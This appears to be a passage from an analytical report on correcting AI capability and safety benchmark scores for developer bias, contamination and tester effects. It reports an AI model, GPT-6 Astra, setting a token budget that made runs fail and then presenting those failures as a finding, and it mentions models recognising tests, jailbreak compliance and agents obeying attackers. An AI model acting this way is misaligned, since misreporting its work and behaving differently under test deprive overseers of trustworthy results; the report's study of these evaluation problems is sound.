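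Faulty questions and contamination can hide each other's effects on a score. In the example above, if memorised answers added eight points to the weaker model's 72%, its score would match its real ability of 80% by accident. A score well above 90% would be suspicious, because a model can reliably match wrong answer keys only if it has seen them or can guess the test makers' mistakes.

### What could serve as the election result

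A neutral authority runs the official vote count, which arrives on a known date, has almost no error by polling standards and measures the same thing that polls ask about. No measurement of AI has all these properties.

| Possible anchor | Does it measure the same thing as public benchmarks? | How often does it arrive? | How precise is it? | Who controls it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out benchmark | Nearly, if the tasks are of the same kind and difficulty | With each major model, if the tester can afford it | About 3 points for 200 tasks | Whoever keeps the tasks |
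| Newly written test | Only if its authors copy an existing test's subjects and difficulty | Once per test, and it ages within months | About 3.5 points for 206 tasks | The authors and those who supply the tasks |
| Long realistic tasks | No, they also require judgement and gathering context | A few times a year | About 2 points for 240 projects, and much worse for a dozen tasks | The organisation that sets and grades the work |
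| Results in real work | No, they also depend on users, prices and workplaces | Months or years after a model's release | Low, because much else changes at the same time | The companies that hold the records |

The precision figures are standard errors and count only the luck in which tasks the test contains.

**Held-out benchmarks** come closest to measuring the same ability. Suppose current models average 80% on a public benchmark and 74% on a held-out one. If people who have seen neither test do equally well on both, the tests are equally hard, and about six points of the public score come from contamination or training for the test. The human comparison is essential because a new version of a question can be much harder than its author intended, as the HellaSwag paraphrases show.

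The estimate of six points would be rough. With 200 held-out tasks, the standard error is about three points, and testing more models doesn't reduce it much because they all take the same tasks. An analyst would need roughly 2,500 tasks to reduce it to one point for a model that solves half of them, which is expensive. *GardenBench* (2026) cites an estimate that the cost of benchmarking frontier models is rising 3- to 18-fold a year. It also cites costs of $26,000 to test GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at its most efficient setting and $40,000 to run nine models once on nine other benchmarks. Testing a closed model also means sending the tasks to its developer's servers, so the tester has to trust the developer not to keep and use them.

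**Newly written tests** avoid contamination for a while. The questions, answers and source documents for Financial Touchstone, which tests how well models understand companies' annual reports, were kept off the web until its publication in late 2025. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) used it to compare twenty models from ten providers. The paper warns that a benchmark nobody has seen may be partly contaminated a few months later, so it also compared models with different training cut-off dates.

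A new test may also measure something new. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, released GDPx in November 2026, with 206 tasks in 11 fields, written with 14 specialised partners. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say they chose fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, including chip design, quantitative trading and biology, and deliberately left out government and real estate. A gap between GDPx and an older index could therefore come from the choice of fields. Scores for single fields are also imprecise, because if the tasks are split evenly, each field has only about 19, and a model that solves half of them has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

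**Long realistic tasks** test whether models with high benchmark scores can produce usable work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposed repeatedly trying models on the tasks people do in their jobs, partly because benchmarks kept hitting the same bottlenecks. In an early trial, AI failed every task. By October 2026, Epoch AI had 11 tasks from its own work, including graphic design, data tools and research planning. Six models each got a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get, and had one attempt per task.

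The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI sets for its staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand over the task. Hong and colleagues describe an experiment in which Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. In November, Epoch AI published results for the newest models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two in its title, which lead the Epoch Capabilities Index.

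These results don't show that the index overstates the two models' abilities by any particular amount, because no level of the index corresponds to "as good as an employee". With 11 tasks and one attempt at each, luck also affects the results a lot. Epoch AI had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it. That makes sense for finding what AI still can't do, but an anchor has to keep its tasks. Adding one solved task to 11 others would raise a 65% average by about three points.

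The Remote Labor Index is larger, and its best result rose from 2.5% at its launch in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026, for Claude Fable 5 (dates from Import AI, 2026). That is a rise from 6 to 38 of the 240 projects, which luck can't explain. But the testers had also improved the harness, adding a second AI agent that criticises the first one's work, and gave Fable 5 up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for most models. The published figures don't separate the improvement in the models from the improvement in the setup, so an anchor can have a house effect too.

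**Results in real work** have the advantage that someone bears the consequences of a wrong judgement. Epoch AI now partly automates the chart-making step in its daily work, which is better evidence of ability at that task than a benchmark score. But a company's decision to automate also depends on the model's price, how easily staff can check its output and what happens when it fails. Hong and colleagues note that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. Inflated scores could explain this, but so could the slow adoption of models that are as good as their scores suggest.

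Held-out benchmarks are therefore the best available anchor for correcting errors from contamination and from training on the test, provided that someone with no stake in the results keeps the tasks. Most have the same format as the public benchmarks, so they can't reveal errors that the format causes. Realistic tasks can reveal those errors, but only by measuring a partly different ability.

### Does capability have a true value?

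An election has one correct result because the law defines how to count votes, but no such rule defines how much mathematics should count relative to programming. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it led the Epoch Capabilities Index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Lee breaks the scores down by field in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167, so which model is more capable depends on how much each field counts.

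Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls such uneven ability "jagged" and argues that Fable 5.2 is often as good as human experts but still well behind them in important parts of many tasks. The Center for AI Safety found that models are no less successful on freelance projects that take people longer. Models still can't do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they can finish in minutes some jobs that take people hours. If there is no single scale on which tasks get harder, an overall score can't be right or wrong the way a poll can. This objection is valid but limited, and it means that an anchor can correct an index only for the kind of task the anchor contains.

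An index can be useful even without a true value to check it against, because users can judge it by what it predicts. Suppose an analyst uses two versions of an index, one corrected for contamination and one not, to predict how a set of models will do on a test that nobody has run yet. If the corrected version is repeatedly more accurate across different tests, the correction works for predicting test results, however one defines "capability".

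A correction must be tested on data that doesn't contain the error it is meant to remove. Contaminated scores predict other contaminated scores well, so a test on popular public benchmarks would favour the uncorrected results. Lin and Lin checked their scale against benchmarks they had left out of the fit, but those results also came from developers, so the check couldn't reveal a bias that all developers share. There seems to be no published test of how well the Epoch Capabilities Index predicts results in real work.

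Part of the objection still applies to the choice of what to predict. A company that buys coding tools and a government worried about hacking would choose different tests, and a correction that improves the forecast for one could worsen it for the other.

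## Applying the corrections to safety evaluations

A government worried about hacking needs three kinds of test. A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could do serious harm if misused, for example by writing a working attack on a web browser. A behaviour test puts the model in a simulated situation where nobody is attacking it and counts how often it sabotages a task, deceives someone or flatters a user who is wrong. A safeguard test measures how often refusals and filters hold when someone tries to get around them.

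An analyst can't put all these results on one "safety" scale, because a refusal lowers the score in a hacking test and raises it in a safeguard test. For its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI switched off the filters around the US models when it measured hacking ability and left them on when it measured safeguards.

### Which way a developer leans

Developers' results on behaviour and safeguard tests lean fairly predictably towards low failure rates, because customers and regulators prefer models that rarely misbehave and are hard to attack. A developer can get a low rate without falsifying anything, since the result of a safeguard test depends on how hard the tester attacks. A developer that stops after a few attempts will report fewer failures than one that keeps going.

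Dangerous-capability tests give a developer reasons to want a high score and reasons to want a low one. A high score can oblige it to tighten security, add filters or limit the release, all of which are expensive and drive away customers. But a high score also helps advertise the model as powerful. A developer can also get a low score without trying, just by missing the prompt or tool that would have brought out the ability.

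This rules out the sponsor term in The Economist's election model, which assumes that a campaign's poll never leans against the campaign. For dangerous capabilities, the prior should be centred on zero and allow both signs. Until a developer has matched pairs, the correction then increases the uncertainty around its score without changing the score itself. Suppose developers' leans have a standard deviation of five points, and a developer with no matched pairs reports 40% on a hacking test with a standard error of three points. The best estimate is still 40%, but its standard error grows to √(3² + 5²), or 5.8 points, and the 95% interval widens from about ±6 to ±11 points.

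The lean may also depend on how close a result is to a safety threshold. Some developers' safety policies set thresholds that trigger new precautions when crossed. A developer has a strong reason to understate a result just above a threshold, but little reason to understate one far below it. Statisticians look for such behaviour in scientific journals by checking whether results cluster on one side of the significance threshold. AI companies have only a few thresholds and cross each one once, so there are far too few cases for this test.

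### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software through Project Glasswing. Anthropic said the model was a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who thought the claims seemed "overhyped" and complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model. Others pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks.

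Anthropic's incentives don't show who was right, because a company would announce a large advance and restrict access whether it was exaggerating to attract attention or had built something dangerous.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence in June. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a version of Epoch's capabilities index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Part of the dispute came from confusion between two versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early version that was close to GPT-5.5, while the Glasswing partners got a stronger one. Several of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated, so two models could get similar scores even if their abilities differed greatly.

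Like the main index, this one doesn't correct for who ran the test. But Epoch AI traces much of the jump to four sources: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, the simulated networks of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and a set of cryptocurrency contracts called SCONE-Bench. Only SCONE-Bench is Anthropic's own, so bias in Anthropic's testing can't explain the whole jump. For three other benchmarks, Epoch AI took its figures from OpenAI's system cards. If those figures are biased, the fit can't separate the bias from the difficulty of the benchmark.

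Anthropic's claim about finding flaws is harder to assess, because no unsaturated benchmark measures this ability. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model is very good at finding flaws but that its advantage over earlier models is unclear.

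CAISI published its own scores for Mythos Preview in July. They are percentages with standard errors.

| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 38.1 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 65.6 ± 2.8 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 48.4 ± 3.0 |

Mythos Preview is 16.5 points ahead of GPT-5.5 at building attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine and slightly behind it on general hacking challenges, though the second difference could be chance. Someone who saw only one of these results could have called Anthropic's claim accurate or inflated, depending on which one they saw. A single "hacking lean" for Anthropic would average together claims with different levels of support.

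AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also describes a step up from earlier models, clearest in simulated attacks with many steps. Quinn, a reporter for the news site DIGIT, stressed that the institute couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. AISI has since tested two newer models on a harder company network. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), it reports that both compromised the hardened network in every completed run, although nobody was defending it and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI, an outside evaluator, considers this support for OpenAI's own rating of the two models' hacking ability as "Critical", which signals high danger.

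### Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic published a report that seems to have understated a danger, four months after critics accused it of overstating a different one. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026).

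METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the differences. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

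The wording of the public statement was misleading because it put Anthropic on the safe side of a limit when the company's own figures could hardly show which side it was on. An analyst who found developer bias and moved Anthropic's estimate by a few hundredths would change almost nothing.

METR also made its own estimate, using benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers, all of which Anthropic provided between August and October. Most of its team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The main benchmark analysis, which relied on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, gave a factor of 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how task difficulty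 is distributed gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well.

The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's describes July and METR's describes October, and the pace may have changed in between. Only the private report and the figure of 1.97 are direct evidence of whether the August statement was fair. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity without seeing the unredacted assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had crossed it, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

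Within about seven months, the same company was accused of leaning in opposite directions. Estimating a separate lean for each company, as poll averages would suggest, still leaves the direction of the correction unknown.

### How independent the outside evidence is

Reuel and colleagues found few results of any kind with more than one source, and safety results are even harder to compare because developers often publish none. Each chapter of CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 has a space for the developer's own results. Z.ai had made claims about the model's overall capabilities, but had published no benchmark results on hacking, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. CAISI's figures in those three areas therefore can't form matched pairs with developer results.

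Outside assessments also often rest on the developer's data. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed its ability to do AI research. METR's main evidence was information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it. The assessment may well be right, but if Anthropic's scores were all too high, METR probably overestimated the model too. An analyst who treated the assessment as independent would then wrongly take its agreement with Anthropic's scores as evidence that the scores were accurate.

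The terms of publication matter too. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and that the company could veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. But readers who see only the reviews a company allowed can't tell how many it blocked. Anthropic could also redact METR's assessment of research speed, but had to let METR disclose when it did. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

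METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports are the closest thing to a track record. In March, METR (2026) found that a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 generally represented the evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) didn't think that Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was "very low". METR had also disagreed with Anthropic in the November review, and both times it found Anthropic too reassuring. A forecaster might start to suspect a bias, but couldn't calculate a correction from a few qualitative judgements by one reviewer.

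Developers can also test each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did this and published their results simultaneously in August 2025. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models appeared seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. No later exchange of this kind seems to have been published.

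Such exchanges are valuable because a rival's results probably lean the other way. If a developer finds that its model complies with 2% of harmful requests and a competitor finds 6% on the same test, the true rate is probably somewhere in between. The midpoint, 4%, is a good estimate if the two lean equally far in opposite directions. The Economist's model makes the same assumption about Democratic and Republican sponsors. The 2025 exercise doesn't allow this calculation, because each company used its own tests. If both companies ran the same test on both companies' models, an analyst could estimate each developer's lean towards its own model, as with capability scores.

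Some differences between models are too large for a modest house effect to explain. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past refusals. The US models complied with 8%. Agents based on the same DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as US frontier models to follow an attacker's instructions. The announcement quotes the US Commerce Secretary on how American AI "dominates", which is a reason to want a second tester from another country. But even if a house effect had raised DeepSeek's compliance rate by ten points and lowered the US models' rate by ten, correcting for it would still leave a gap of 66 points.

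### Why rare failures defeat averaging

The most serious failures are ones that developers hope never to see, so the typical result is a count of zero. If a model fails at a true rate p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model fails 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A test with no failures in 300 trials therefore rules out only failure rates above about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In general, the upper limit on the failure rate after n trials with no failures is about 3/n. CAISI's test of malicious hacking requests has 30 questions, so even a perfect result would be consistent with a failure rate of almost 10%.

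Suppose that a developer runs five batches of 300 trials and publishes only one clean batch, if it gets any. At a true rate of 1%, at least one of the five is clean 22% of the time. The table shows how much the four unpublished batches matter.

| True failure rate | One batch of 300 is clean | At least one of five batches is clean | All 1,500 trials are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 99.9% | 22% |
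| 0.5% | 22% | 72% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 5% | 22% | Practically never |
| 2% | 0.2% | 1% | Practically never |

If a model fails 0.5% of the time, a developer with five tries can usually show a batch with no failures, but the full record would almost always contain some. Selection distorts this result more than an ordinary score, where the best of five runs is a point or two too high, because it changes the finding from "this model fails" to "no failures found". A developer could do this innocently, by fixing the prompt after each failure it considers a fluke and restarting the count.

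A house effect is equally hard to estimate. If a developer reports a failure rate of 0.5% and the true rate is 1%, the developer and the outside tester would each need about 4,700 trials for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Shrinkage doesn't help much either, because with so few failures the estimate stays close to the prior, so the analyst would mostly be reporting an assumption.

The calculation also makes the result look stronger than it is, because it treats trials as independent. Ten rewordings of each of 30 requests make 300 trials, but if the model fails only on one unusual type of request that nobody included, it will pass all 300. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

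The average success rate of attacks can be the wrong measure of safeguards even when failures are common. If 30 known attacks never work on a model and one always does, the average is 3%, but an attacker who tries them all will succeed every time. CAISI therefore reports the most successful of 31 public hijacking attacks for each model. Choosing and scoring that attack on the same scenarios would normally exaggerate its success, because the top result is partly luck, so CAISI chooses it on one set of scenarios and measures it on another. None of the 31 attacks ever hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated attacker kept refining its attempts, the model resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed US ones. A safeguard score means little without the tester's attack budget, which affects it much as the harness affects capability scores.

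### What the state laws will add

Three US state laws will make developers disclose more. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article by The Paypers, summarises the main duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. The statute also requires large developers to summarise their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to state how far outside evaluators were involved. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent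 audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

A framework published in advance can work a little like a register of planned tests. If a company commits to testing for a danger and its next release summary doesn't mention that testing, readers can ask why. The summaries of outside involvement should help analysts find results that might form matched pairs.

Incident reports will provide some information about failures in real use, which no benchmark measures. But a company with ten times as many users will have more incidents with an equally safe model, so incident counts alone can't show which model is safer. California's reports go to a state office that will start publishing information from them in 2027, but only in anonymised, combined form, so readers won't be able to compare developers. None of the three laws seems to require a company to publish how many trials or batches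 it ran, which readers need to know to judge a clean result. An auditor may be able to see those records under the Illinois law, but how much the public learns will depend on what the auditor can publish.

### Where an index would work and where it wouldn't

A corrected index needs failures or successes that are common enough to count, several testers who can run the same tests, and agreement on what counts as a failure. Hacking ability meets these conditions best. Most hacking benchmarks are scored automatically by checking whether an exploit works, and AISI, CAISI and the makers of benchmarks have all tested some of the same models.

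| Safety question | Better approach | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| How well does the model hack in tests? | Corrected index | Outsiders can repeat the tests, and scoring is mostly objective |
| How often do known attacks get past its safeguards? | Corrected index for a fixed attack budget | Failures are common in many models |
| How often does it flatter or mislead users? | Index, if graders agree | The results depend heavily on who or what judges the answers |
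| Could it cause a catastrophe in very rare cases? | Audit | Tests are too small to measure the rate |
| How much does it speed up its developer's research? | Audit | The evidence is confidential |
| Are the safeguards working in every product? | Audit | A benchmark tests only the setup it is given |

Grading is the main obstacle for behaviour tests. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. One, who works on mental health, said even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counts as harm. Others didn't want to remove such disagreement, because they think it reflects real differences in values. If so, an index would have to state whose standard it uses, since correcting one grader towards another would only replace one view of harm with another. The interviewees from industry said their companies base safety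 decisions on internal attacks, user logs and feedback rather than published benchmarks. Five interviews can't show how common this is, but an index built from public safety benchmarks may miss the evidence developers consider most useful.

Some failures don't appear in any test of a model. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic didn't run its bioweapon filters on conversations between its models and contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* found this in the August risk report. The filters could have scored perfectly on a benchmark throughout those eleven months. Tests also reveal little about rare events. If one chat in a million went badly wrong, the 133 million chats would contain about 133 such cases, but a tester would need three million trials without a failure to show that the rate was lower than that. An auditor could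 instead check the logs to see whether the filters were running, and search them for cases the filters would have caught.

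## Building and checking a corrected index

Most of the parts for a corrected index already exist, including public databases of scores and the extended capability equation. Getting enough independent results and finding out whether the correction works are harder.

### The procedure

1. Collect every published score, with its date and whatever the publisher discloses about the harness. The analyst should save a copy of each page, because figures can change within hours of a launch, as Forlini found with GPT-6 Astra. Missing settings should go down as unknown. There will be many, since Reuel and colleagues found no token limit for 95.6% of results and no temperature for 93.9%.

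2. Match the models and benchmark versions, and delete copied scores. Reuel and colleagues trace each score through five levels, from a family of benchmarks down to the exact metric. A score of 0.994 for GPT-5 "on MATH" turns out to be its accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, as run by Artificial Analysis. Even one version can hide different task sets. OpenAI has reported SWE-bench Verified on 477 of its 500 tasks, while Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. A model that solves 80% of the 477 and would fail the other 23 has a full score of 76.3%.

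3. Fit the capability equation with its added terms for tester, developer and harness, using matched pairs to estimate the developers' leans. In its report AI 800-3, NIST fits related models, which estimate several sources of variation at once, to results for 22 AI models on three benchmarks. It finds that they often measure uncertainty more precisely than current methods do.

4. Publish an interval for every model, wide enough to cover the uncertainty in the correction and a margin for errors that all testers share. Models with little data should get wider intervals. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does this for a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, because its estimate rests on one benchmark with 41 tasks.

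5. Revise the estimates as independent runs arrive, and keep the old versions. The EvalEval Coalition, which maintains Evaluation Cards, already versions its corrections.

The last step can change an estimate a lot. Suppose a developer reports 80%. After subtracting the average gap of five points, the analyst expects an independent score of 75%, with a standard deviation of 11 points. An outside tester then gets 72%, with a standard error of 3 points. Weighting the two estimates by precision gives 72.2%. The new result carries 93% of the weight, so the five-point correction hardly affects the estimate for that score once there is a single independent run.

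### How many matched pairs it takes

The 95% interval from SPAR's 194 matched pairs implies a standard deviation of 10.8 points for individual gaps. To estimate one developer's bias to within two points, with 95% confidence, an analyst would need

(1.96 × 10.8 / 2)² ≈ 112 pairs.

Covering ten developers would take more than 1,100 pairs, about six times as many as Reuel and colleagues found in total. The number needed is probably higher, because gaps on the same benchmark tend to be similar. If the pairs come in groups of five with a within-group correlation of 0.3, the number needed for one developer rises to about 250.

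Much of the spread probably comes from differences a planned study could control, such as harnesses or reasoning settings. In a planned overlap, several evaluators would agree to run the same models on the same questions, using the developer's harness at least once. The table shows how the requirement falls as the spread shrinks.

| Standard deviation of the gaps | Pairs to get within 2 points | Pairs to get within 1 point |
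|---|---|---|
| 10.8 points (the 194 pairs) | 112 | 448 |
| 6 points | 35 | 138 |
| 4 points | 15 | 61 |
| 2 points | 4 | 15 |

Nobody knows which row a planned study would reach. When Epoch AI checked seven self-reported scores on GPQA Diamond, the gaps between the reported and checked scores had a standard deviation of only one point, but the gaps could be much larger on agent benchmarks.

Using the same questions also reduces the noise. If a model solves half of a 200-question test, and the developer and the outsider each draw their own 200 questions, noise alone gives the gap between their scores a standard error of 5 points. If they share the questions and average five runs each, the standard error falls to about 1.6 points, using Sida Wang's formula for run-to-run variation. If noise were the only source of spread, the analyst would need three pairs instead of 24.

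Adding more pairs from one outside tester doesn't remove that tester's lean. Suppose testers' leans have a standard deviation of two points and the remaining variation in the gaps has a standard deviation of four. If one tester runs 48 models, the estimate of the developer's bias has a standard error of 2.1 points. If four testers each run the same 12 models, the total work is the same but the standard error is at most 1.5 points.

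### Checking the index against hidden scores

An analyst can test the correction by hiding some independent scores and predicting them from the developers' scores, once with the correction and once without. The most realistic version of this test is to fit the index to everything published before a certain date and predict the independent scores published afterwards.

The simplest correction, subtracting five points from every developer's score, would reduce error only slightly. For gaps like those in the 194 pairs, the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared miss) would fall 9%, from 11.9 points to 10.8. An analyst would need about 150 hidden pairs for an 80% chance of detecting this improvement. Because so few pairs are available, the analyst would have to reuse them, for example by splitting them into ten groups and predicting each group from the other nine.

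The result can also depend on the error measure. Suppose three quarters of developers' scores are 0.2 points too high and the rest are 19.4 points too high, for the same average of five. Subtracting five points from every score lowers the root-mean-square error from 9.7 to 8.3 but raises the average absolute error from 5.0 to 7.2, because most of the scores were nearly right before the correction. An analyst should therefore report both measures for each benchmark. A correction that is small on GPQA Diamond and large on agent benchmarks could improve both measures.

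The intervals need a test too. Of 100 hidden scores, about 95 should fall inside their 95% intervals, and any count from 91 to 99 is consistent with that. Very wide intervals would pass this test easily, so the analyst also has to compare their widths. With a spread of 10.8 points, an accurate interval for a single unchecked score extends 21 points each way, which is too wide to separate most leading models.

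Passing these tests wouldn't prove that the index works for every model. SPAR acknowledges that its pairs over-represent models that both the developer and an outsider chose to test. Obscure models may have different gaps. Even a correction that predicted independent scores perfectly would reproduce any error that the independent testers share with developers.

### Rerunning tests instead

Artificial Analysis and CAISI avoid developer bias by running the tests themselves. Where outsiders can do this, correcting developers' scores is mostly a waste of effort. Given the spread in the 194 pairs, one independent run with a standard error of three points provides as much information as about 13 corrected scores.

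But outsiders often can't run the test. OpenAI's hallucination figures for Astra come from an internal benchmark, and METR had to rely on Anthropic's own scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released. Even after Kimi K3's release, UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their hacking tests on it because of how Moonshot hosted it. Testing can also be expensive, especially on agent benchmarks, where one model's run can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

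The correction is least reliable for tests that outsiders can't access. An analyst would have to assume that a developer's scores are as biased on a private test as on public ones, even though nobody can catch the developer exaggerating on the private one. The corrected score might still be the best estimate available, but its uncertainty interval should be wider than one calculated from paired developer and independent scores on public tests.

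Independent runs can also improve the correction. Suppose developers publish 500 scores in a year and an outside tester can afford to repeat 50. If the tester picks those 50 at random, it can estimate the average gap between the developers' scores and its own for all 500 to within about three points. Testing only the most famous models would produce good scores for them but reveal little about the others. Since readers care most about the famous models, a tester might reasonably divide its budget between the two approaches.

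### How developers would respond

A correction that developers know about could change what they report. Suppose three models would each score 75% in an honest test, and the index subtracts five points from every developer's reported score. The honest developer ends up with 70%, one that exaggerates by five points gets 75%, and one that exaggerates by ten gets 80%. Honest developers would then have a reason to start exaggerating. If they did, the average gap between reported and honest scores would grow, and the index would subtract more points, further lowering the corrected scores of developers who stayed honest.

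Basing each developer's discount on its own record weakens this incentive only if the record is informative. If developers' true leans again have a standard deviation of two points, and each developer has ten matched pairs as noisy as the 194, the index would give a developer's own record only a quarter of the weight. If a developer added four points to every score, the index would remove only one of them. It would remove 3.6 if planned overlap reduced the standard deviation of the gaps to two points.

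Another option is to rank models by the lower end of their intervals. A developer's unchecked score of 80% would become 75% after the correction, with a lower end of about 54%. An independent result of 72% would raise the lower end to about 67%, so the developer would gain from independent testing even though the tester's score was lower. The drawback is that small developers would rank badly simply because nobody had tested their models.

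A developer could still keep a clean record by exaggerating only the scores it expects nobody to check. Random checks make this harder. If outsiders repeat one score in ten, chosen at random after publication, a developer that inflates 20 scores has an 88% chance of having at least one of them checked, while a developer that inflates only two has a 19% chance.

### Truong and colleagues on random tests

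In *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper for NeurIPS 2026, Truong, Wang and colleagues analyse a related use of randomness. They ask how a tester can get developers to train for all the abilities that matter, including some the tester doesn't know about.

They model this as a game. The evaluator announces how it will choose and score tasks, the developer decides what its model should be good at, and the evaluator then draws the tasks. The developer wants the highest published score, while the evaluator wants good performance on every task that matters to society, weighted by how much each one matters.

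If the evaluator publishes a fixed list that leaves out some tasks, the developer trains for the list. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed list or scoring rule can guarantee the best outcome for society. If the evaluator instead draws one task at random from a secret list, the developer does best by training for everything it thinks might be on the list. For example, a developer that knows its model gives poor medical advice in Swahili has a reason to fix the problem as long as it believes the test might cover it, even if the evaluator has never thought of testing this.

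Society's loss, compared with the best possible model, is then at most

4 × B × TV(what matters to society, what the developer expects).

B is the largest difference between two models' scores that any task allows. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any group of tasks. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the distance is 0.1, the loss is at most 0.4. This limit is loose. The loss can never exceed B, so the formula is uninformative once the distance reaches 0.25.

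A score based on one task is also very noisy. Drawing k tasks per round divides the variance by about k, but each round reveals more of the evaluator's habits. After t rounds the developer has seen kt tasks, and the limit on the loss is proportional to kt / (kt + N), where N is the number of tasks that exist. With 400 tasks and ten rounds, this fraction is 0.17 if the evaluator draws eight tasks per round and 0.44 if it draws 32. To counter this, the evaluator has to keep finding its blind spots, for example through user complaints, and shift the test towards them.

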